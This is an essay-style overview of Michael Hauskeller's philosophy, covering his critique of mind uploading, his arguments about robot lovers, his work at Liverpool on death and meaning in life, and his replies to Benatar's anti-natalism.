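Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to build a software model of it and then run the model. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, describes this as the logical end of a process that began with artificial limbs, pacemakers and cochlear implants. He does not dispute that the scan may become possible. His target is the hope of surviving death this way, which depends on four assumptions:

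1. A mind depends on the functional relations between the parts of a brain and not on what the parts are made of, so a working model of a brain would be conscious.
2. The model's experiences would be like those of the person scanned.
3. A mind exactly like that person's would be that person's mind.
4. A person is essentially a mind, so that losing the body would not matter much.

Functionalism is the view that minds depend only on functional relations. Ned Block argued against it by imagining the population of China following instructions so as to imitate the workings of a brain. If functionalism is true, the whole population should have a mind of its own. Hauskeller finds this absurd but doesn't think it refutes functionalism, since nobody has tried it. In his view, we can settle the question only by building an emulation and seeing what happens.

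But it isn't clear what the experiment would show. An accurate model of a talkative person's brain would describe its toothaches and insist that it was conscious, whether or not it felt anything, because the original would do the same. The experiment would therefore leave Hauskeller with the model's behaviour and the same doubt about whether the model felt anything.

Hauskeller argues that even a conscious model might have different experiences, because the same structure need not carry the same content. He borrows an example from Jorge Luis Borges, whose fictional author Pierre Menard writes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word but mean something different. Arthur Danto made the same point about artworks that look alike. The example establishes little more than a possibility. Menard's text differs from Cervantes's because a different man wrote it in a different century, and it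 would take a further argument to show that a pain depends on its history in that way.

The assumption about copying is more vulnerable. Two copies of *Ulysses* may be exactly alike (qualitatively identical) without being one and the same thing (numerically identical). A defender of uploading can answer that both contain the same novel, which survives when one copy burns, and that a mind is like the novel. Hauskeller replies that a novel needs a reader. If two people read *Ulysses* at the same pace, so absorbed that neither has any other thought, their minds may match completely for an hour, but they do not become one person. He argues that a mind likewise needs a self to have it, and that an exact copy of the mind might belong to another self.

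This is much easier to judge when the original survives. IEET describes a proposed nanotechnology scan that would map the working brain without destroying it. Suppose a dying woman has this scan and goes home, while a program with all her memories starts up in a computer. From then on she and the program have different experiences, and when her illness gets worse, it is no comfort to her that the program feels well. If the program is not her while she is alive, it cannot become her when she dies. A scan that destroyed her brain would produce the same program, and the only difference would be that she died sooner.

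David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who is far friendlier to uploading, makes the same argument in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010) and calls the two survivors BioDave and DigiDave. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, reports that people often defend this verdict by saying the stream of consciousness stays with the original body. One reply is that the woman has branched and continues as both. Another comes from Derek Parfit, who held that identity is not what matters in survival, so a sufficiently similar successor is about as good as going on living. But most people who want to upload themselves want to be there afterwards, so they would have to change what they want to accept Parfit's answer.

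Hauskeller also considers a defence of uploading based on Arnold Zuboff's argument that being a self is a single quality, the same in every mind, which an upload would therefore have too. He replies that if Zuboff is right, everyone else already has this quality, so he will live on in other people when he dies and uploading is unnecessary.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

The strongest reply to Hauskeller avoids copying. Ray Kurzweil describes Jack, who gets a cochlear implant, then better vision, then a memory implant, and finally has his whole brain scanned and replaced with circuits. Jack's friends still recognise him after each earlier change, which raises the question of why they shouldn't after the last.

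Hauskeller compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one at a time. He thinks a ship has no identity apart from what we decide to call it, but a self does, because somebody is either still there or not, whatever other people say. He adds that small steps can lead to a sudden change. Water at twenty degrees stays liquid if one cools it by a degree, but that does not mean it will never freeze. Similarly, the self might survive many replacements and then disappear at a critical point.

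He adds that there is reason to expect this at Jack's last step, because that step involves copying, while the earlier ones only altered something that was already there. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's claim that it makes no difference whether the change is gradual or sudden, but it does not apply to a procedure in which every step is small.

Chalmers describes a procedure in which surgeons replace one per cent of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job, until no biological tissue remains after a hundred months. It would be strange to say that the patient died in any particular month. In earlier work Chalmers had asked what would happen to consciousness during such a replacement. If it faded gradually, patients would at some stage see only a washed-out pink while alert and sincerely reporting bright red. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a handful of neurons would end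 a full inner life. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably continue. If it continues without a break, the patient has about as strong a claim to have survived as any of us has after an ordinary year.

Hauskeller can still insist on the freezing point, at which the self disappears. This might happen in month forty-three, with another conscious self taking over with the same memories, and nobody, including the patient, would notice. But living cells replace much of their material all the time, so a self that can disappear unnoticed during surgery could also have disappeared unnoticed in ordinary life. It seems more reasonable to trust continuity in both cases or in neither. Danaher, in IEET's *Can we upload our minds?*, agrees that copying a mind does not by itself preserve the person, but he doubts some of Hauskeller's rebuttals.

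The remaining assumption is that a person is essentially a mind. Hauskeller attributes it to "information idealism", the belief that everything real, including life and thought, is at bottom information. He objects that awareness is a way of processing information, not a further piece of it. He also calls the separation of mind from body a kind of Cartesian dualism, a charge the commentary *Downloading Hauskeller* describes as provocative but "perhaps not unjust". Yet his own idea of a self that has a mind as a reader has a book also sounds rather Cartesian. To avoid this, he identifies that self with the living, embodied person, who breathes and has a pulse even when unconscious.

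He then suggests that the brain may not produce the mind and could be more like a window, which we need in order to see but which does not do the seeing. This is unpersuasive, because brain injuries can change people's tastes, tempers and loyalties, while damage to a window does not change the person looking through it. He makes a better, simpler point when he observes that we love people for the way they hold a knife or sip their tea, and that it would be hard to love a program, perhaps even if the program were oneself. At best, he thinks, uploading would preserve a "stripped-down, rudimentary self". This argument is about whether such a future is worth wanting, and it holds even if Chalmers is right about survival.

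### Automatic sweethearts

A robot with a face and a voice might be easier to love than a program. Hauskeller (2013) took up the question in a blog post, *Do Automatic Sweethearts Work?*, which starts from the American pragmatist William James, who held that a statement has no real meaning if its truth makes no practical difference. In 1909 James saw a difficulty for this view and imagined an "automatic sweetheart", a body without a soul that laughs, talks, blushes and nurses us exactly as a loving woman would. He thought nobody would regard it as her equal, because we value such treatment mainly as a sign of what the other person feels. Believing that the sweetheart has no soul would therefore make a practical difference to the lover, even if it always behaved like a loving woman.

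Edgar Arthur Singer, another American philosopher, attacked this a year later. He held that consciousness is the behaviour itself, not something we infer from it. If he came to think his mistress had no soul, he said, he could mean only that a stifled yawn or a hardening of the eye had made him fear what she might do next.

Hauskeller replies by following Singer's test to its conclusion. Real lovers yawn, lose interest and sometimes leave, while a machine can be built never to do so, so by Singer's standard the machine has a soul and the human being doesn't. Hauskeller found the same reversal in literature. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", the student Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, a wooden doll who can say little more than "oh! oh! oh!", and feels completely understood. When Clara, his clever fiancée, argues with him, he calls her a lifeless automaton. Hauskeller observes that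 Olimpia can reflect Nathanael's whole existence only because she has none of her own. Ovid's Pygmalion, disgusted by real women, carves a statue that suits him better.

This shows that people who want such machines may be after something other than an equivalent of a human lover. It does not refute Singer, who could reply that yawning is part of what a soulful creature does and that a perfect machine would have to yawn too. *Sex and the Posthuman Condition* (2014) uses the same sort of myths and stories to examine the improved sex life that enthusiasts promise, with greater pleasures, better-controlled emotions and robot partners.

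Hauskeller (2017), in *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists*, presents the matter as a dilemma. He defines a person as a being that is self-aware, meaning there is something it is like to be it, and self-concerned, meaning it cares what happens, especially to itself. A pseudo-person only behaves as if it were both. The chapter appeared in *Robot Sex*, a collection that Danaher edited with Neil McArthur.

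Suppose first that robot lovers are pseudo-persons. According to the summary of *Automatic Sweethearts for Transhumanists*, love and sex with them will then never be as satisfying as with a real person. One could object that a lover who never finds out will be just as satisfied. Hauskeller, who had written about Robert Nozick's experience machine in 2004, could draw on it in reply. The machine would give people any experiences they liked, yet many who consider it would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to have friends, not just the feeling of having them. This shows only that the deceived lover lacks something valuable, which is not quite the same as being less satisfied.

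If the robots are real persons, they have moral status, and it is a serious question whether anyone may build them to order. They also did not choose their partners, and Hauskeller holds that it is more satisfying to be loved by someone who does so freely than by someone programmed to. The contrast with human beings is less sharp than it looks, since nobody decides to fall in love, and upbringing and hormones strongly influence it. But human lovers can leave, and nobody installed their affection for the benefit of the person who receives it. A robot that could also leave would avoid much of this objection, but it would be of little use to a buyer who wanted certainty.

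In a review of the volume, McClelland (2017) writes that Hauskeller believes sex robots will be persons. This misrepresents Hauskeller, who starts by assuming that they will not be, and considers real persons as the alternative.

Hauskeller ends the chapter by arguing that the wish for such partners reveals a wish for complete autonomy, which other people limit simply by having wills of their own. To be entirely independent, transhumanists would have to cut all ties to other persons and live in a world of their own making, and its ideal inhabitants would be robots that only seem to be persons. Many transhumanists would not recognise themselves in this, and wanting fewer constraints is very different from wanting no company. But this is Hauskeller's mythological reading at its most effective, because it takes the transhumanist promise literally and describes the life of someone for whom it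 came true.

### Machines in fiction and the question of morality

Much of this work draws on novels and films, and such fiction is the main subject of *The Palgrave Handbook of Posthumanism in Film and Television* (2015), which Hauskeller edited with Thomas Philbeck and Curtis Carbonell. His own chapter, "Life's a bitch, and then you don't die", is about "postmortality" on screen. Pseudo-persons are particularly difficult to portray on film because living actors usually play them, so the audience sees the face of someone who feels. In print, a writer can simply tell the reader that such a character has no inner life, as Hoffmann eventually does in his story.

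Hauskeller returned to science fiction in "What Is it Like to be a Bot?" (2021), a chapter on the morality of intelligent machines in the collection *Minding the Future*. The title adapts that of Thomas Nagel's paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", which argued that one could know everything about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like for the bat to use it. Hauskeller had already used Nagel's phrase in 2017 to define self-awareness, and that definition has consequences for any machine, whatever its purpose. If a machine were neither self-aware nor self-concerned, nothing would matter to it and nobody could wrong it by switching it off, even if it kept every promise and never harmed anyone. A machine that was both would have a claim on us, even if it behaved badly.

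## Liverpool: heading the department and writing on death and meaning, 2018 to 2026

Hauskeller became head of philosophy at Liverpool in January 2018. By that July he had told Jones about a new project on how knowing that we will die affects our sense that our lives are meaningful, and was planning two books on it. Much of his work as head served this project. He and Oliver Hallich, a philosopher at the University of Duisburg-Essen, held a workshop on anti-natalism in Liverpool in November 2019. He organised a Royal Institute of Philosophy conference there the following year, and the sixth International Conference on Philosophy and Meaning in Life in June 2024. The University of Liverpool's *Professor Michael Hauskeller* page lists him in 2023–24 as head of department and co-ordinator of a module on the meaning of life and death.

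The author note in Hauskeller's *Meaning in Life*, published in March 2025, still lists him as head of department. The University of Liverpool's *Staff* page, which lists visiting researchers for 2026–27, names Panayiota Vassilopoulou as head, so he had given up the post by then.

He remains a professor and is one of three directors of the Olaf Stapledon Centre for Speculative Futures, with Will Slocombe from the English department and Joanne Fitton from the university's libraries and museums. Stapledon worked at Liverpool for much of his career, according to the University of Liverpool's *Speculative Futures* page. His novel *Last and First Men* follows humans and their descendants for two billion years. *Sirius* is about a dog with a human mind, a subject close to Hauskeller's own writing about post-dogs.

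The Olaf Stapledon Centre for Speculative Futures brings philosophers, literary scholars and archivists together to study how people imagine the future, especially in science fiction. Its members run a master's degree in science fiction studies, give public lectures, put on exhibitions and advise organisations on technological change, according to the centre's *Olaf Stapledon Timeline for Last and First Men* page. On the centre's *Contact Us* page, Hauskeller lists the nature of time as a new interest, including how its passing affects our lives.

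Hauskeller sees his work on meaning as an extension of his work on enhancement. He had come to think that people disagreed about enhancement mainly because they had different ideas of what makes life worth living. Two people may agree, for instance, that a drug would add fifty healthy years, but disagree about whether that is good, because one wants as much life as possible and the other thinks a life needs a shape, with youth, middle age and an end. More research on the drug would not help resolve their disagreement.

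Hauskeller finds this clearest in the debate on radical life extension. On his University of Liverpool profile he writes that supporters seem to think life is meaningless as long as we have to die, whereas opponents tend to think it would be meaningless if we did not. This is a little too neat, because many supporters would like more time with their grandchildren but do not think their lives pointless without it. Still, both views have had serious defenders, including Leo Tolstoy, who for a time held the first.

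### Tolstoy, James and Camus

*The Meaning of Life and Death*, which discusses ten writers, including Tolstoy, came out in the autumn of 2019, a few months before the pandemic. Hauskeller later told Annika Loebig in an interview for *Philosophy Now* that he doubted the pandemic had made people think much about their own deaths. "Death has to strike close to home to be perceived as real," he said. The main character of Tolstoy's story *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* is a good example. Ivan learned at school that Caius is a man, that men are mortal and that Caius is therefore mortal. He never doubted it, but he does not really apply it to himself until he is dying.

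Tolstoy had a similar shock without being ill. In *A Confession* he describes how, at about fifty, rich and famous, he began to ask what his life was for. He could not see why he should manage his estate or educate his son if they would all die and be forgotten. He compares himself to a traveller in a fable who hangs from a branch inside a well, with a wild beast above him and a dragon below, while two mice gnaw at the branch. The traveller licks honey from the leaves, but Tolstoy says the honey no longer tasted sweet to him. He later noticed that the peasants around him lived and died without this trouble, and he tried to share their faith. The peasants are a problem for the view that death makes life meaningless, since they were as mortal as he was.

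William James, whose example of the automatic sweetheart Hauskeller had already discussed, worried about lives that were too comfortable. He once spent a week at Chautauqua, a lakeside resort in New York State with concerts and lectures and no crime or poverty, and was relieved to leave. In another essay he recalls travelling through the mountains of North Carolina and finding the settlers' clearings hideous, until a local man told him that people there were only happy when bringing new land under cultivation. James realised that the settlers saw the charred stumps as the results of their own hard work.

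The Chautauqua story is useful for arguing against transhumanist utopias. The story about the settlers matters more to Hauskeller's later position, because it suggests that outsiders are badly placed to judge whether a life has meaning.

Albert Camus wrote about Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill forever and watch it roll down again. He thought our position was much the same, because we want the world to make sense and find no sense in it. He advised us to carry on in full knowledge of this and concluded that we must imagine Sisyphus happy, though it is less clear what Sisyphus would be happy about.

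### Dying too late

The best-known argument against living for ever comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who took it from a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, is more than three hundred years old because her father, a court physician, tried out an elixir on her. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everyone. She tries to recover the recipe before the effect wears off, but in the end she refuses it and dies.

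Williams thought death was an evil because it frustrates what he called "categorical" desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires, such as the wish for a decent lunch, are ones a person has only on the assumption of being alive. But he argued that an endless life would eventually use up a person's categorical desires. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that could interest her will already have happened to her. If her character keeps changing, it is doubtful whether she now has any reason to want the distant future she is offered.

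Many critics reply that we would not necessarily run out of things to live for. Some pleasures, such as music, seem to bear repetition indefinitely, and the world keeps producing new things. In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) accepts these objections but denies that they damage Williams's argument. On his reading, Williams needs to claim only that we might run out of things to live for, and that if we did, we would have died too late. That we might run out is much easier to defend than that we must. People are used to thinking of dying too early as a misfortune, and Hauskeller wants them to recognise that dying too late is one as well.

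This makes the argument safer but weaker as a reason to refuse a longer life. The mere possibility of boredom has to be weighed against the near certainty that many people will die while they still have plenty to live for. *Life Extension and the Badness of Death* judges life extension by what death takes from people and finds it often desirable. Hauskeller had also conceded in *Better Humans?* that people who tired of a very long life could end it. Elina's case suggests that this might be harder than it sounds, because she nearly takes the elixir again out of fear, long after she has stopped enjoying anything.

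On Tolstoy's worry, Thomas Nagel pointed out that if a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd. The idea that death gives life its meaning is also questionable. A deadline can make people choose carefully, but few people love their work or their friends because they will eventually lose them.

Hauskeller edited the papers from the 2020 conference, including his own, as *Death and Meaning* (2021). He has also continued to write about ageing. In 2025 he and Liam Shore, a doctoral researcher at Liverpool, published an article on the ethics of tests that use chemical marks on DNA to estimate how far a person's body has aged.

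### A life that feels meaningful

*Meaning in Life* is the second of the books Hauskeller planned in 2018. It defends subjectivism about meaning in life, the view that a life is meaningful if the person living it experiences it as meaningful. Hauskeller accepts the consequence that people who feel their lives are meaningful cannot be wrong about it.

A surgeon might save hundreds of lives but be bored by the work and not care about it. Objectivists hold that the work can still make the surgeon's life meaningful, while subjectivists hold that it cannot unless the surgeon cares about it. The survey *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in life* (2022) also describes a mixed view, hybridism, which requires both that the person cares and that the thing is objectively valuable. Martela (2022), in *Axiological Values Grounded in Basic Motivational Dispositions*, writes that subjectivism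 has "fallen out of fashion" because some of its implications are so counterintuitive.

One such implication concerns trivial lives. Richard Taylor, an American philosopher, imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and gave him an overwhelming desire to roll stones. Sisyphus would spend eternity doing what he wanted, and Taylor thought this was all the meaning a life could have. Susan Wolf, the leading hybridist, objects that meaning comes from loving things that are worthy of love, and a rolling stone is not. Hauskeller adds the example of a fridge magnet collector who finds deep meaning in the magnets. A subjectivist must say without qualification that this collector's life is meaningful.

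This is more plausible than it sounds. A chess grandmaster's life's work can look pointless to anyone who does not play, and a scholar of a dead language may have very few readers. Hauskeller also criticises what he calls the "world-changer paradigm", which takes people of great importance as the model of a meaningful life. By that standard, hardly anyone's life has much meaning. Loebig's interview describes his subject as "democratising meaning", which is a fair description of what an alternative to that paradigm would do.

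His discussion of Henrietta Lacks shows how hard it is to measure a life's meaning from outside. Lacks died of cancer in 1951, and researchers grew cells that her doctors had taken without her knowledge. The cells helped in the development of the polio vaccine and in a vast amount of later research. If good consequences are enough to make a life meaningful, hers was extraordinarily meaningful, although she never knew about them and did nothing to bring them about. It seems more natural to say that her cells were useful. A shovel can be useful too, and Hauskeller examines a theory that might grant it significance.

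People usually want the things they love to be worth loving. Suppose a woman writes to a lonely prisoner for twenty years, feels that the letters give her life its meaning, and then discovers that a bored clerk invented him. She would probably say that it had all been meaningless. A subjectivist has to reply that the letters were meaningful until she found out. One can defend this by comparing meaning to pain, since a person may be wrong about the cause of a pain but not about being in pain. The comparison is open to doubt, because the woman's experience seems to have included a false belief about the prisoner.

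Hauskeller considers a more extreme version of the problem, a "meaning machine" that directly produces the experience of meaning. If experience is all that counts, a life attached to the machine would be as meaningful as any other. This limits how he can use Nozick's experience machine to argue against robot lovers. He can still say that people want real friends as well as meaningful lives, but not that the deceived person's life has less meaning.

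Cruelty is the hardest case for subjectivism. A death camp guard might believe he is serving a great cause and feel more fulfilled than ever before. Hauskeller calls this the "meaningful evil challenge" and argues that subjectivism can meet it. His definition commits him to saying that the guard's life is meaningful. The most direct defence is that calling a life meaningful describes it without praising it, much as one might admit that the guard was happy or brave. The meaningfulness of his life doesn't make it good or give anyone a reason to tolerate it.

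Hauskeller also connects the search for meaning with the attraction of evil, which the view can explain more easily. Violent movements recruit people partly by offering them a purpose, and this is hard to explain if what they offer cannot be meaning. An objectivist can answer that the recruits only thought they had found meaning. Another option is "anti-meaning", which Nyholm and Campbell (2022) describe in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life* as the opposite of meaning. The guard's life would then be worse than a merely pointless one.

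The dispute is partly about a word, since everyone agrees that the guard is evil, but it also affects how much meaning matters. Parents hope that their children's lives will be meaningful, but none would be reassured to hear that a son had found meaning as a guard in the camp. If Hauskeller is right, meaning is sometimes not worth having, so people who ask how to live cannot be asking only about meaning.

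Neither side in this dispute needs a purpose for the universe. James Tartaglia, a keynote speaker at the 2024 conference, calls himself a nihilist in the sense that he thinks there is no meaning *of* life, by which he means that nothing created us for a purpose. A subjectivist can agree and still find plenty of meaning *in* life. A cosmic purpose might even be unwelcome. Nozick observed that existing to provide food for travellers from another galaxy would hardly make our lives more meaningful to us. Hauskeller edited the conference papers for the *Journal of Philosophy of Life*, which published them in January 2025.

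### Whether anyone should be born

Hauskeller's trust in people's experience of their own lives also explains much of his disagreement with David Benatar, the South African philosopher who is the best-known defender of anti-natalism. This is the view that coming into existence is a harm and that people should not have children. Hallich and Hauskeller (2022), in *Introduction*, explain the asymmetry on which Benatar relies:

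- The absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to notice it.
- The absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses it.

A person who never exists therefore gains by avoiding pain and loses nothing by going without pleasure. It follows that never existing is better than any life with some pain, even a delightful life whose only pain is a pinprick. Benatar supports the asymmetry by pointing out that people do not grieve for the pleasures missing from uninhabited Mars, though they would be sorry to hear of Martians in agony.

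Benatar also thinks that our lives are much worse than we believe. People remember good things more readily than bad ones and get used to hardship, a tendency psychologists name after Pollyanna, the cheerful orphan of a children's novel. Hauskeller (2022) responds in *Anti-natalism, Pollyannaism, and Asymmetry*, subtitled "A Defence of Cheery Optimism". He argues that we have no basis for distinguishing a life that feels worth living from one that is, so people cannot be overrating their lives by some hidden standard. He also argues, against Benatar's asymmetry, that no existing person would have been better off never existing, and that having children is therefore neither a duty nor a wrong.

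The first reply works well against Benatar's overall verdict. Benatar might show that a man who remembers forty terrible days had four hundred. But if the man still thinks his life was worth living after learning the correct number, it is hard to see how anyone could overrule him.

The second reply may go too far, because if nobody would have been better off never existing, the same is true of a child who lives for one week in constant pain. Hardly anyone thinks it is morally neutral to knowingly conceive such a child. Hauskeller could answer that it is wrong to create a bad life even if the child is not worse off than it would otherwise have been. Benatar would then say that ordinary lives are bad too, and the two would again disagree about whether people are good judges of their own lives.

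Hallich, his co-editor, disagrees and offers a qualified defence of the asymmetry in the same special issue of the *Journal of Value Inquiry*. Among the other five critics, Ema Sullivan-Bissett argues that Benatar's picture of life is so bleak that death would be the lesser evil, a conclusion Benatar rejects. Erik Magnusson thinks anti-natalists have a more promising argument from risk, because parents expose a child to possible catastrophe when the child had no need to exist. Benatar answered all seven papers in *Misconceived* (2022). Hauskeller also wrote a short story on the subject, "Mother Knows Best" (2021), which he describes as a "rather gloomy commentary" on moral enhancement and anti-natalism.

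### Conversations, suicide and the dead

Hauskeller says he is a generalist and "not really an expert on anything in particular". He compares philosophy to therapy rather than science, and describes it as an attempt to understand a puzzling world and our place in it. He does not know whether philosophy can answer the questions this raises, and suggests that keeping them alive may matter more than answering them.

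That may be why he has turned to dialogue. In 2020 he and the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith published an online exchange on what it means to be a man or a woman. *The Things That Really Matter* (2022) is a book of philosophical conversations on what its subtitle calls the cornerstones of life. *Dialogues on the Meaning of Life*, which Routledge published in December 2025, takes Socrates as its model and uses fictional speakers to discuss topics including God, nihilism, transhumanism, friendship and death. Hauskeller says it is probably his last book on meaning in life. Dialogue suits a subjectivist, who can let a character find meaning in something odd without recommending it to everyone.

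His chapter "Suicide and Life's Meaningfulness" appeared in *The Oxford Handbook of the Philosophy of Suicide* in 2026, and *Meaning in Life* also has a chapter on the subject. Camus called suicide the one truly serious philosophical problem, but denied that the lack of an ultimate purpose was a reason for it.

Despair is a difficult case for subjectivism. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, George Bailey thinks his life has been worthless until an angel shows him how much worse his town would have been without him. An objectivist can say that George was mistaken. But if meaning lies in experience, his life really had lost its meaning for him, and the angel helped him recover it. A subjectivist can still tell someone in despair that such experiences change, often with help, and that how they feel now is poor evidence of how they will feel next year. William James went further in an 1895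 lecture, arguing that trusting life to be worth living can help make it so. Hauskeller's own chapter in *Meaning in Life* moves from the rationality of suicide to what he calls "moral faith".

In 2026 he was finishing a book called *Dead Bodies*, on what they are and how people should treat them, which Routledge is due to publish in 2027. *Meaning in Life* already discusses whether anything that happens after a death can harm the person who died. If the meaning of a life lies entirely in how the person experienced it, nothing done to the corpse can reduce it. Yet most people think medical students should not play games with a body in the dissecting room. One explanation is that the dead person would have objected, and another is that it would upset the family. Neither applies if the person never thought about the matter and has no known relatives.
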